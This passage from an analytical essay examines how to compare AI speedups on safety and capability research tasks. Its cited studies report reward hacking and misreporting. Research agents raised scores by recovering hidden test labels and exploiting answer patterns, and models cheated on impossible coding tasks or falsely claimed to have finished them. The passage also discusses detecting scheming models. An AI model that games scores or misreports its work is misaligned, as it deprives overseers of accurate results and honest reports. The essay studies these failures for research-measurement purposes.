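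An earlier Anthropic project had an even more one-sided result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose the safety problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* because progress on it could be scored. The task is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, which stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means no improvement on the weak model, and 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

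However, when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The agents had also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often the right one. They worked out the hidden labels of some test examples by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score move. On a coding set, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers had worked hard to make the tests difficult to cheat, but none of them had predicted these tricks.

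Cheating was less common in the study of ten failures. A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, about two thirds of them for rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure. In the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) wrote that an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works, "not a fallible human". The revised version refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because fallible humans chose the benchmarks beforehand.

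Neither project measured speedup, but they suggest that agents can make fast progress on safety work when it has a good metric, and that much of the remaining human effort goes into designing that metric. Wen and colleagues say the bottleneck in alignment research is moving to metric design.

### Agents without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that no program can grade. They gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished conference papers, one question per agent, and asked each paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the input data of models that make predictions from tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, a GPU budget and full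 internet access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and wrote papers about negative results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the other paper a 1, both clear rejections.

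The agents could ask AI reviewers for comments as a substitute for a score. Their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the points that the human experts raised later. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI judge of research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. They can't tell whether this tool was reliable, because both papers were bad and a tool that rejected everything would have done equally well.

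Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents both here and in the study of ten failures, which makes the contrast in results more interesting. But the comparison isn't a clean test of verifiability, because Kirgis and colleagues set a much higher bar (a paper good enough for a leading conference) and the questions needed a longer chain of decisions. The persona question, which came from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is close to safety research, while the other is about general reliability. The two failures therefore fit the idea that the lack of a score matters more than the field, though two questions can't establish that.

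The results are compatible with a sizeable speedup on such work, since a researcher could keep the decisions and delegate only the engineering. If 60 of 100 hours were engineering, and AI cut those to 6, the speedup would be 100/46, or about 2.2. The 40 hours of judgement would keep it below 2.5, however good the agent's engineering became.

There are other reasons for caution. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The team couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic limits what the model can do in frontier AI research. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when the team gave it the data-change question in a different software setup.

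### Errors that nobody notices

Reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could see that the work was bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses safety work whose flaws reviewers can't see. It calls a task fuzzy if it lacks clear success criteria, and hard to supervise if human judgement of the result is also systematically wrong.

Their main example is estimating whether a new model is scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal). Researchers can't safely release a possibly dangerous model to see what it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much they can infer from these. They also have to combine many results whose weaknesses may overlap. Suppose ten papers each have a 30% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten missing it would be about six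 in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all miss the model if it were false, the chance is at least 5%.

People make these mistakes too, but the authors expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training a model on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some errors may also be unlike anything a person would do, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. And reviewers may have to hurry through far more research. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment an over-optimistic safety assessment might not be exposed until a dangerous AI is released.

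If this is right, some recorded speedups on safety tasks are too high, because they include wrong results that reviewers accepted. Let $u_0$ be the share of accepted results that are wrong without AI, and $u_1$ the share with AI. Dividing each time by the share of results that are right gives the time per correct result, so

$$\text{corrected speedup} = \text{recorded speedup} \times \frac{1-u_1}{1-u_0}$$

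Suppose a study records a speedup of 3 in both fields, and 10% of accepted results are wrong without AI. With AI, the share of wrong results stays at 10% for capability tasks but rises to 40% for safety tasks. The corrected safety speedup is 3 × 0.6/0.9 = 2, so the ratio of capability speedup to safety speedup is 1.5 instead of 1. This correction is still lenient because it treats a wrong result as worthless, and a wrong result that leads people to trust a dangerous model would be much worse than no result.

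It is less clear how much of this applies to current research. The paper mentions that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. But somebody caught those errors, so they are evidence that models make mistakes, not that the mistakes escape notice. The paper also describes many current errors as relatively easy to catch. The experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no trouble catching errors, though they had spent months on the same questions. One of the AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its praise in their final reports. A study with less expert graders could easily have counted those papers as successes.

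Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about much empirical alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he argues that it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, though he thinks some other alignment research may be especially hard to judge. The AI Security Institute researchers would probably reply that even routine work contains hidden judgement calls. For example, a researcher attacking a model to find its weaknesses has to decide which behaviours to look for. Still, their argument is much stronger for the final verdict on a model's safety than for a task like making a filter resist known jailbreaks, which is a reason to rate each safety task separately instead of treating them all as uncheckable.

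Another objection is that capability research is full of vague judgements too. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, accepts this. It is hard to say whether a research idea is good when someone proposes it, but in capability research the answer shows up later in benchmark scores or profits. Alignment researchers may never get a direct answer that is safe to obtain. The author thinks the main question is whether anyone can find alignment tasks with feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct. Chen and colleagues have a related worry about their own method. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each test would take much longer than their half-hour training runs, and alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities.

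On balance, the argument gives a good reason to expect some overstatement of safety speedups, but no estimate of its size. Researchers can count errors that ordinary reviewers miss and specialists catch by having specialists recheck a random sample of accepted results from both fields without knowing which ones involved AI. This gives rough values for $u_0$ and $u_1$, which are probably too low because some errors can't be detected by anyone.

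### Rating and matching tasks

To match tasks on verifiability, a designer has to rate how easy each one is to verify. Four properties of the check matter, and each can be rated from 0 (easiest to verify) to 3. The cut-offs below are suggestions.

| Level | Cost of a check, as a share of human baseline time | Delay before the verdict | Error rate of the check | Raising the score without doing the work |
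|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 1% | Minutes | Up to 2% | Nobody finds a way in a day of trying |
| 1 | 1–10% | Up to a day | 2–10% | Possible, but another test exposes it |
| 2 | 10–50% | Up to a month | 10–30% | Possible, and only reading the work exposes it |
| 3 | Over 50% | Longer, or never | Over 30%, or unknown | The verdict depends on how convincing the result looks |

The designer can measure the effort and delay of checking by timing people as they check finished results. The results should be ones people produced without AI, because any extra time needed to check AI's results is part of what the study is meant to measure.

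Researchers can estimate the error rate by having reviewers judge a mixture of good results and results with planted flaws. Where nobody knows the right verdict, two reviewers can judge each result independently. Whenever they disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, so their average error rate was at least about 12.5%, which is level 2. This method misses errors that both reviewers make, and these may be most common on the tasks that are hardest to supervise.

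To rate how easily someone could game the score, the designer should let an agent attack it for a fixed time. Wen and colleagues found that asking experts to imagine the attacks isn't enough. This agent should differ from those in the study, so that the rating depends less on the model whose effect the study is measuring.

The four levels shouldn't be added up. A prediction about next year's models might have levels 0, 3, 0 and 0, because the answer will be clear and easy to check but will come late. A chatbot's instant rating of an essay's persuasiveness might have levels 0, 0, 0 and 3. Both total 3, but an agent could spend an afternoon raising the essay's rating, whereas it would get no feedback on the prediction in that time.

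A simple matching rule is that paired tasks must have the same level for gaming, and at most one of their other levels may differ, by one step. For example, the earlier safety task of writing 100 questions that reveal whether a model hides its mistakes has levels 2, 1, 2 and 1. The rule would pair it with its twin, the set of questions about planning ten steps ahead, which has levels 2, 1, 1 and 1, but not with raising a model's arithmetic score, which has levels 0, 0, 0 and 1.

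The levels are too coarse to match tasks on checking time, which directly affects speedup. Two ten-hour tasks could both be at level 2 even though one takes 1.1 hours to check and the other takes five. If AI did the work for each in an hour, their speedups would be 4.8 and 1.7. Checking time therefore needs a caliper too, and a factor of 1.3, as for task length, would be reasonable.

A designer who can't find two tasks that are equally easy to verify can change one of them. Hiding a capability task's score until the end makes the task harder to verify, but it also makes it unlike real capability work, where people look at scores all the time. Building a scorer for the safety task is more useful if such a scorer could also exist in practice.

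### Two sets of pairs

A study can estimate how much of the gap comes from verifiability by giving each safety task two capability partners. In the matched set, the partner has the same verifiability as the safety task. In the unmatched set, it has the same length, difficulty and phases, but the researcher draws it at random from the capability tasks that fit, whatever their verifiability. Let $G_M$ be the gap in the matched set and $G_U$ the gap in the unmatched set. The part of the gap tied to verifiability is then

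$$\ln G_U - \ln G_M$$

Suppose the typical speedup is 1.5 on the safety tasks, 2.25 on the matched capability tasks and 3.6 on the unmatched capability tasks. The capability speedup is then 1.5 times the safety speedup with matching and 2.4 times without it. Verifiability therefore accounts for a factor of 1.6 (2.4 / 1.5), a little over half of the unmatched gap on the log scale.

Because both sets contain the same safety tasks, the safety times cancel out of the difference. The factor of 1.6 is 3.6 divided by 2.25, so it measures how much poor verifiability lowers the speedup in capability research. If poor verifiability lowers the speedup more in safety research, for instance because AI's errors there are harder to spot, the extra loss remains in the matched gap of 1.5. A matched gap above 1 could therefore still reflect the effects of poor verifiability.

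Some safety tasks are so hard to check that no capability task matches them, so they can appear only in the unmatched set. The researcher should report them separately, because including them would make the two sets differ in more than verifiability. Their recorded speedups are probably the least trustworthy in the study, so specialists should devote a disproportionate share of their rechecking to them.

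## What the researcher and the model already know

How much a researcher knows about a field mostly affects how long a task takes without AI, while how much the model saw of that field in training can only affect how long the task takes with AI. People confuse the two because they call the task "unfamiliar" in both cases, and safety tasks are often unfamiliar to both the researcher and the model. But the researcher's unfamiliarity can raise the measured speedup, and the model's can lower it.

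In an invented example, a task takes six hours for someone who knows the field. A newcomer spends six more hours learning the code library and reading earlier work, and so needs 12. If the model saw plenty of similar material in training, AI cuts the work from six hours to two and the learning from six to one. If it saw little, AI cuts the work only to four hours and the learning only to five. The speedups are then:

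| | Model saw plenty of similar material | Model saw little |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialist** | 6/2 = 3 | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| **Newcomer** | 12/3 = 4 | 12/9 ≈ 1.3 |

The newcomer's speedup is higher than the specialist's when the model saw plenty and slightly lower when it saw little. If a task consists of $W$ hours of work and $L$ hours of learning, and AI shortens the work by a factor of $b$ and the learning by a factor of $a$, then

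$$\text{newcomer's speedup} = \frac{W+L}{W/b + L/a}$$

This is a weighted harmonic mean of $a$ and $b$, so the newcomer gains more than the specialist whenever AI shortens learning by a larger factor than it shortens work.

### Experienced developers in code they knew well

Much of the evidence on familiarity comes from METR's 2025 trial, in which AI made developers 19% slower. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own open-source projects for an average of five years and had each made about 1,500 changes to the code. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines. When allowed AI on a task, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Economists had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

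The team looked for evidence on 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some for five of them, including the developers' familiarity with their projects. In the second half of the trial, developers rated each task before learning whether they could use AI on it. They rated their experience with that type of task from 1 ("never done this type of task before") to 5 (expert), and recorded whether they could do the task from memory or would need to look things up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and tasks they could do from memory. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence, since it covers only half of the tasks and the trial was too small to test many such comparisons reliably.

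The developers' comments suggest how this happens. AI saves people time looking things up, and experts spend little time on that. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes) for the first time, estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. A developer who maintained a specialised part of a project said of the AI agent that there was "no way agent mode can do better than me". Experts also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which odd-looking line of code has to stay because old data depends on it. The model lacked this knowledge, and the developers found it hard to supply. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

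Studies tend to find larger gains from AI among less experienced people. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites an average productivity gain of 14 to 15% for customer support workers who used AI, and 34% for novices. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes field trials of 4,867 developers, in which the average gain was 26% but senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) includes a study in which less experienced developers produced more and better work without AI. The same review concludes that familiarity with a particular project matters as well as general programming experience, so a paired study should record both how senior people are and how well they know the subject of the task.

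The models in METR's trial are long out of date, and the 19% figure describes only early 2025. The pattern is more likely to persist than the number, because even a much better model saves little learning time for someone who already knows what the task requires.

### Why METR changed its design

METR's second round gave unreliable results for several reasons. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put people off. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long any single task took.

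Developers also chose which tasks to submit. A participant in the 2025 trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Unfamiliar tasks are usually more daunting, so this selection probably leaves a sample of tasks that developers already know how to do, on which AI helps least.

The raw results of the second round don't show an obvious effect of familiarity. AI shortened tasks less for the newcomers than for the returning developers, even though the newcomers' projects were more varied than those in the first round and included smaller and newer ones, where one might expect AI to help more. But the confidence intervals overlap heavily (15% less time to 9% more for the newcomers, 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers) and the selection problems are severe, so the difference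 is weak evidence either way.

METR listed several alternatives, including shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps at higher pay. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or on none, which would reduce selection bias in the tasks but increase it in the people, and make small effects harder to detect. Surveys are cheaper, and METR (2026) calls them a useful complement, though flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. According to the publisher O'Reilly, the 349 technical workers in METR's May 2026 survey put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's research staff, who know how wrong such estimates can be, reported the smallest gains.

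Another option was to give everyone the same fixed task, which METR later did in its study of the fine-tuning script. Paired studies will mostly have to do the same, since people's own to-do lists rarely contain matched pairs. Fixed tasks also prevent participants from holding back the ones they dread. However, participants won't know code written for a study as well as code they have worked on for five years. Designers of paired studies therefore avoid METR's selection problem but must decide how much participants should know when they start.

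### Machine learning engineers on both halves of a pair

Suppose a study recruits machine learning engineers, who are easier to find than safety researchers, and has them attempt both tasks in each pair. They know the capability task's field but are new to the safety task's. In the example above, if the model was trained on plenty of material from both fields, their speedup is 3 on the capability task and 4 on the safety task. The speedup gap is 0.75, which suggests that AI speeds up safety research more. Specialists would have had a speedup of 3 on both tasks and a gap of 1. The same artifact could completely hide a real gap of 1.33 in favour of capability work.

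If the model's training included little about the safety task, the error is smaller and in the opposite direction. Specialists would have speedups of 3 and 1.5, a gap of 2, while the engineers would have speedups of 3 and 1.3, a gap of 2.25. So a researcher can't correct for participants' unfamiliarity with a subject without also knowing how well the model's training covered it.

Participants who are unfamiliar with a field also distort the matching. If the engineers provide the human baseline times, the study records a safety task that takes a specialist six hours as a 12-hour task, and pairs it with a capability task that takes people who know that field 12 hours.

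Another problem is that newcomers who use AI may not reach the same standard, even if their result passes the test. O'Reilly reports that AI helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but that people whose skills were far from the subject did 13% worse than experts at carrying out the work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested 59 computer science students on a programming task and then on an extension of it. Coding agents made the students more productive and masked differences in their background skill, but those who used agents understood their code less well, which made it harder to extend. The students had five years of coding experience on average and weren't doing research, but safety projects also involve building on one's own earlier results. A paired study can test for this by asking each participant to make a small extension to the finished work and counting the time it takes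 in both conditions.

The newcomer's speedup is the right one to measure for some questions. Safety research is a small field, and a company that moves engineers into it wants to know how quickly they can contribute with AI. A study of newcomers should say that it estimates their speedup, since specialists may gain less.

### Making familiarity equal

The most direct remedy is to have safety researchers do the safety tasks and capability researchers do the capability tasks. If the study randomly decides who works with AI within each group, it doesn't matter that one group is faster overall, because this affects the times with and without AI equally.

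However, the groups may differ in their experience with AI tools, which is separate from their knowledge of the subject. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) had developers at a robotics company complete tasks with and without an AI agent on two separate days. The agent didn't help them finish more tasks, work faster or produce solutions that functioned better, and their inexperience with agents was a major factor. By the second day, the gap in code quality and readability between solutions made with and without the agent had narrowed, but the gap in functionality mostly remained. Becker and colleagues saw no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, so a few hours of practice may not be enough. If capability researchers use agents every day and safety researchers don't, some of the measured gap between the groups will come from practice with the tools. The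 study should give everyone the same tools and training, and record how many hours each person had already spent using such tools.

Researchers trained in both fields can do both halves of a pair, which avoids comparing two groups of people who may differ in their experience with AI tools. Few people are equally good at, say, interpretability and optimising training code, and those who are may be unusually able, so their speedups may not apply to others. They are probably most useful as a check on a small number of pairs. If the gap between their safety and capability speedups is similar to the gap found with specialists, differences between the two groups of specialists are unlikely to explain the result.

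A study that has to use a mixed pool of participants can record a familiarity rating for every attempt, as METR did. The rating can then enter the regression described earlier:

$$\ln T = \alpha_p + \beta_1\,\text{AI} + \beta_2 X + \beta_3\,(\text{AI}\times X) + \beta_4 K + \beta_5\,(\text{AI}\times K) + \varepsilon$$

Here $K$ is the familiarity rating from 1 to 5, $X$ is 1 for safety tasks, and $\alpha_p$ is a constant for each pair. The adjusted speedup gap is still $\exp(\beta_3)$, but now compares people who know the two subjects equally well. If $\beta_5$ is 0.1, each extra point of familiarity makes the speedup about 10% smaller. With this value, if participants average 4 on capability tasks and 2 on safety tasks, an adjusted gap of $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, would appear as a raw gap of 1.

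Participants should give the rating before they know whether they can use AI, because people who expect AI's help may well feel more confident. The ratings are also subjective. A safety researcher's 3 on interpretability may represent more knowledge than an engineer's 4, so it helps to add a count, such as the number of projects a person has completed with the library. The regression can't help if every safety rating is 1 or 2 and every capability rating is 4 or 5, because no one in the data has the same familiarity with both fields.

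The study can also let participants learn the subject before timing starts. If a four-hour warm-up replaces four of the six hours of learning that the newcomer in the example needs, the safety task takes eight hours without AI and about 2.3 with it, where the model saw plenty of similar material. The speedup then falls from 4 to 3.4, much closer to the specialist's 3. Participants should probably do the warm-up without agents, since the students in *(Im)Paired Programming* learned less when agents did the work. A warm-up can teach someone how a library works but can't give them years of unwritten knowledge. To check whether the warm-up was long enough, the researcher can give some participants twice as much time and see whether their speedups differ.

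### What the model saw in training

Code for training language models is common in public text. Tutorials, course notes, forum answers and thousands of projects include code that loads data, computes a loss and updates weights in much the same way. Far fewer people use libraries for interpretability or for overseeing AI agents, and these libraries change quickly, so there are few public examples and many are out of date. The forecaster discussed earlier also expected this.

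The difference varies by task. Fine-tuning a model to resist jailbreaks uses ordinary training code, which is common in the assisting model's training data. AI companies keep much of their code for very large training runs secret, so public text may cover some capability work poorly too, though a company can train its own models on its own code.

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that models do worse with rarely used code. It tested whether models could correctly call the functions of cloud services, and recorded how often each function appeared in public code. For the rare functions, GPT-4o wrote a valid call only 38.58% of the time. Newer models surely do better, but the link between frequency and accuracy is a reason to measure coverage instead of assuming it is equal.

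### Knowing the subject and having seen the solution

General coverage means that the model saw a lot of material about the subject and its tools. Contamination, a more serious problem, means that it saw the solution to the task itself. General coverage is part of how AI helps in real research, so it belongs in the gap as practised, and a paired study should remove it only when estimating the matched gap. The effect of a leaked solution should count in neither gap, because a researcher working on an open problem has no existing solution to use.

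Leaked solutions alone can produce a gap between the capability and safety speedups. Suppose AI gives a speedup of 2 on every task, except that three of the ten capability tasks come from a public benchmark whose solutions the model has memorised, and the speedup on those is 8. The geometric mean for the capability tasks is $2^{0.7} \times 8^{0.3} \approx 3$. If no safety solutions leaked, the measured gap is 1.5. The error would inflate the safety speedup instead if the researcher had taken the safety tasks from published papers and written the capability tasks from scratch.

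A benchmark based on the NanoGPT speedrun, the public training contest mentioned earlier, illustrates how hard it is to tell from scores alone whether a model remembers a solution. Each improvement in the contest comes with a public script and an explanation. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the improvements into tasks. An agent receives the script of one record and tries to match the next record's time, with or without hints. Its score is the share of the improvement it recovers:

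$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

If the old record is 300 seconds, the new one is 250 and the agent reaches 280, the agent has recovered 40% of the improvement. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The best results were about 40% with a pseudocode description of the change and 46% with pseudocode, a text description and a short paper.

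Some of the records were probably public before the models' training data ended, yet the models rarely reproduced them, even when given a description of the change. So exposure to a solution doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. The agents also did worse on later records, which could be because the models had less exposure to them or because the later changes were more complex. Zhao and colleagues tested models from early 2025, and warn that separating memory from skill will become more important as scores rise.

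The newer evidence shows much more clearly that models remember benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the benchmark of 500 bug fixes mentioned earlier. For each problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini gave the corrected line of one fix when it had only the task's identification number. Opus quoted a comment from the code of another fix word for word.

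In one of OpenAI's examples, the model's knowledge fell between general coverage and a remembered solution. The tests for a change to Django, a web framework, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it knew of this parameter from notes on a later version of Django, and it added it. The model didn't need to remember the fix to have an advantage over a person who had only the description.

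OpenAI also found that models that had seen a problem were more likely to pass it, because they had information that the description left out. The leak therefore helped models more when the tests were flawed. Of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, often failed, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

### Four ways to measure coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is a count of the public repositories that use a library and the papers that use a method. A study can set a caliper on the logarithm of the count, so that the two tasks in a pair differ by no more than, perhaps, a factor of ten. These counts are rough, because thousands of repositories may be copies of one tutorial, and a count made today includes material that appeared after the model's training ended. AI companies also filter public text and add private and generated data, which outsiders can't count.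 A task can also use a very common library for a rare purpose, as when a researcher uses ordinary training code to make a model hide a goal.

The researcher can also question the model without tools, for example by asking it to write 20 function calls from memory. A few of the requested functions should not exist, to test whether the model makes up details. This measures what the model learned more directly than a count, but the researcher has to repeat it for every model. It also comes close to matching tasks on how good AI is at them, which would hide the gap the study is meant to detect, so the questions should cover facts about the library rather than the skills the task requires.

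Questioning a model can also detect leaked solutions, as in OpenAI's audit, but it is better at proving a leak than at ruling one out. A model may fail to recite a solution that still influences its work, and OpenAI found some leaks only by using carefully worded prompts. The questions also need to avoid giving the answer away. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5 asked the questions and another model checked that they didn't reveal too much.

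Writing tasks after the model's training data ends rules out leaked solutions more reliably, but it doesn't remove the training data's general coverage of the topic, since a new problem in a common library still uses that library. The protection also ends whenever a newer model comes out, and each new set of tasks needs new human baseline times. Agents with internet access can find anything published since the cutoff. The cutoff can also be unclear. Zhao and colleagues could say only that a programming tool released in August 2024 had possibly appeared after their models' training data ended.

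The remaining option is private code. Epoch AI considers the contamination risk of SWE-bench Verified high and warns that the benchmark's results may not apply to closed-source code. Private code is less likely to have leaked into training data, but the company that owns it may have trained its own models on it, and other researchers can't check the results. The familiarity problem also returns, because only insiders know the code well. OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately for testing, although writing them takes a lot of resources.

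A benchmark with fewer leaks can still have other flaws. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because leaks there were rarer and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, for instance because hidden tests enforced requirements that the prompt omitted. A paired study would do best to match on counts, drop any task whose solution a model can recite, and include some newly written pairs. If the gap is similar on the new and older pairs, leaked solutions probably aren't causing it.

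### Giving the agent the documentation

If AI is weaker on safety tasks only because it saw little about their libraries, giving it the documentation may only partly fix this. Jain and colleagues found that documentation raised GPT-4o's share of valid calls to rare functions from 38.58% to 47.94%, so more than half were still invalid. When the search system retrieved the wrong pages, documentation lowered results on common functions by as much as 39 percentage points. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) found that retrieved documentation helped with less common libraries and also with Pandas, a very popular one. It recommends that developers write varied code examples, since too few can mislead a model.

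Documentation helped even less on a harder task. One speedrun record depended on FlexAttention, the programming tool released in August 2024. When Zhao and colleagues gave their agents a blog post explaining it, with examples, the share of the improvement that the agents recovered fell from 0.09 to 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.10 to 0.06 for o3-mini. These shares are so small that the drops may mean little, but the blog post clearly didn't produce a large gain. All of these results come from older models. Current agents can read far more text and often look up documentation themselves, so a paired study would have to repeat the test.

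The test needs documentation for both tasks, available to people as well as agents. Suppose the specialists in the invented example have speedups of 3 on the capability task and 1.5 on the safety task, a gap of 2. The researcher then writes a guide to the safety library and an equivalent guide for the capability task. The capability guide has no effect because the model already knew that library. The safety guide cuts the time on the safety task from four hours to two with AI, and from six hours to five without it. The safety speedup is now 2.5 and the gap is 1.2. A researcher who kept the old six-hour baseline would calculate a speedup of 3 and conclude that there was no longer a gap.

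If the gap shrinks this much, the model mostly lacked information that someone could easily supply, and safety teams could narrow the gap by writing better guides. If the gap doesn't shrink, the explanation is less clear. Coverage may not be the cause, or a guide may not be able to replace the thousands of worked examples a model sees for a common library. The guide also leaves out experts' unwritten knowledge.

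The reverse test can separate these explanations. The researcher makes a copy of the common library with every function renamed and some of the conventions changed, and gives the documentation to both the agent and the participants. If the capability speedup falls from 3 to about 1.5, the model's experience with the original library probably explains the gap. The changes also make the library less familiar to the participants, which would itself change the speedup, so they need enough warm-up time to get used to the new version.

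## Compute intensity and waiting time

An agent that writes perfect code for a library still has to wait while the code runs. Suppose a task takes $T$ hours without AI, made up of $L$ hours of human labour and $M$ hours of machine time, when the person is waiting for a training run or a test to finish. If AI makes the labour $a$ times as fast and leaves the machine time alone, then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T}{M + L/a}$$

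Machine time therefore caps the speedup, just as checking time does: however large $a$ becomes, the speedup stays below $T/M$.

In an invented example, a capability task and a safety task each take ten hours, and AI makes the labour on both five times as fast:

| | Capability task | Safety task |
|---|---|---|
| Labour without AI | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Machine time | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Total time with AI | 6.8 hours | 3.6 hours |
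| Speedup | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Highest possible speedup | 1.7 | 5 |

The speedup gap is 0.53, which seems to favour safety research even though AI sped up the labour equally in both tasks. If the forecaster discussed earlier is right that safety research is less limited by compute, this effect can cancel out confounds that work against safety tasks, such as poor verifiability. If AI made the safety labour only 1.67 times as fast, the safety task would take 6.8 hours, the same as the capability task. The gap would then be 1, even though AI sped up the capability labour three times as much.

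The gap also changes as AI improves. It is 0.75 when AI doubles the speed of labour, 0.53 when AI makes labour five times as fast, and approaches 0.33 as labour speeds up further. A study repeated every year with better models would show a growing advantage for safety research, even if AI always sped up labour equally in both fields.

### What happens during the wait

People often do other work while a run finishes. If the researcher in the example spends all six machine hours on another project, the capability task takes four hours of their time without AI and 48 minutes with it, a speedup of 5. Working on several things at once is now common in at least one company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more and more of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at the same time, and that its research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays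 for every eight hours of human labour.

Agents can also run experiments in parallel. If the six machine hours are six independent one-hour runs, an agent with three GPUs can finish them in two hours, and the capability speedup rises from 1.5 to 3.6. A person could do the same without AI, but preparing and watching several runs takes labour, which AI reduces. Parallel runs don't help when each run depends on the result of the one before, but an agent can still save time by starting the next run at night, when a person would have left the machine idle until morning.

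The formula treats machine time as fixed, but AI can change it. An agent that catches a bug before a run starts saves the hours the failed run would have taken. If AI halved the machine time in the example, the capability speedup would be 2.6. But AI makes it easy to launch experiments that a person wouldn't have bothered to run. If the agent used 12 machine hours instead of six, the task would take 12.8 hours, longer than without AI.

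Data from OpenAI suggest that people do run more experiments. According to The Rundown AI, the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. However, OpenAI's available compute also grew, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

Access to hardware can also differ between teams. Suppose the safety team in the example has low priority on a shared cluster and waits six hours for its two-hour run to start. The task now takes 16 hours without AI and 9.6 with it, so the safety speedup falls from 2.8 to 1.7, and most of the apparent advantage of safety research disappears. The drop comes from how the company allocates hardware, not from the task itself. Chan and colleagues include the distribution of compute among the metrics that companies could collect fairly easily, and a breakdown by team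 would show whether this happens.

The agents use hardware that could otherwise run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. They found no public data on how much of any company's research spending goes to running AI.

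### Three remedies

#### Equal hardware and run time

The most direct remedy is to give both participants in a pair the same hardware and to pair tasks with similar machine time. The researcher should measure machine time without AI, since AI can change how many runs people start.

A caliper on the share of time spent waiting should be tighter when both tasks involve little waiting, because the same difference in waiting then creates a larger false gap in speedup. If AI speeds up labour by a factor of 5, tasks that are 40% and 50% waiting have speedups of 1.9 and 1.7, a false gap of about 15%. Tasks that are 5% and 15% waiting have speedups of 4.2 and 3.1, a false gap of 33%.

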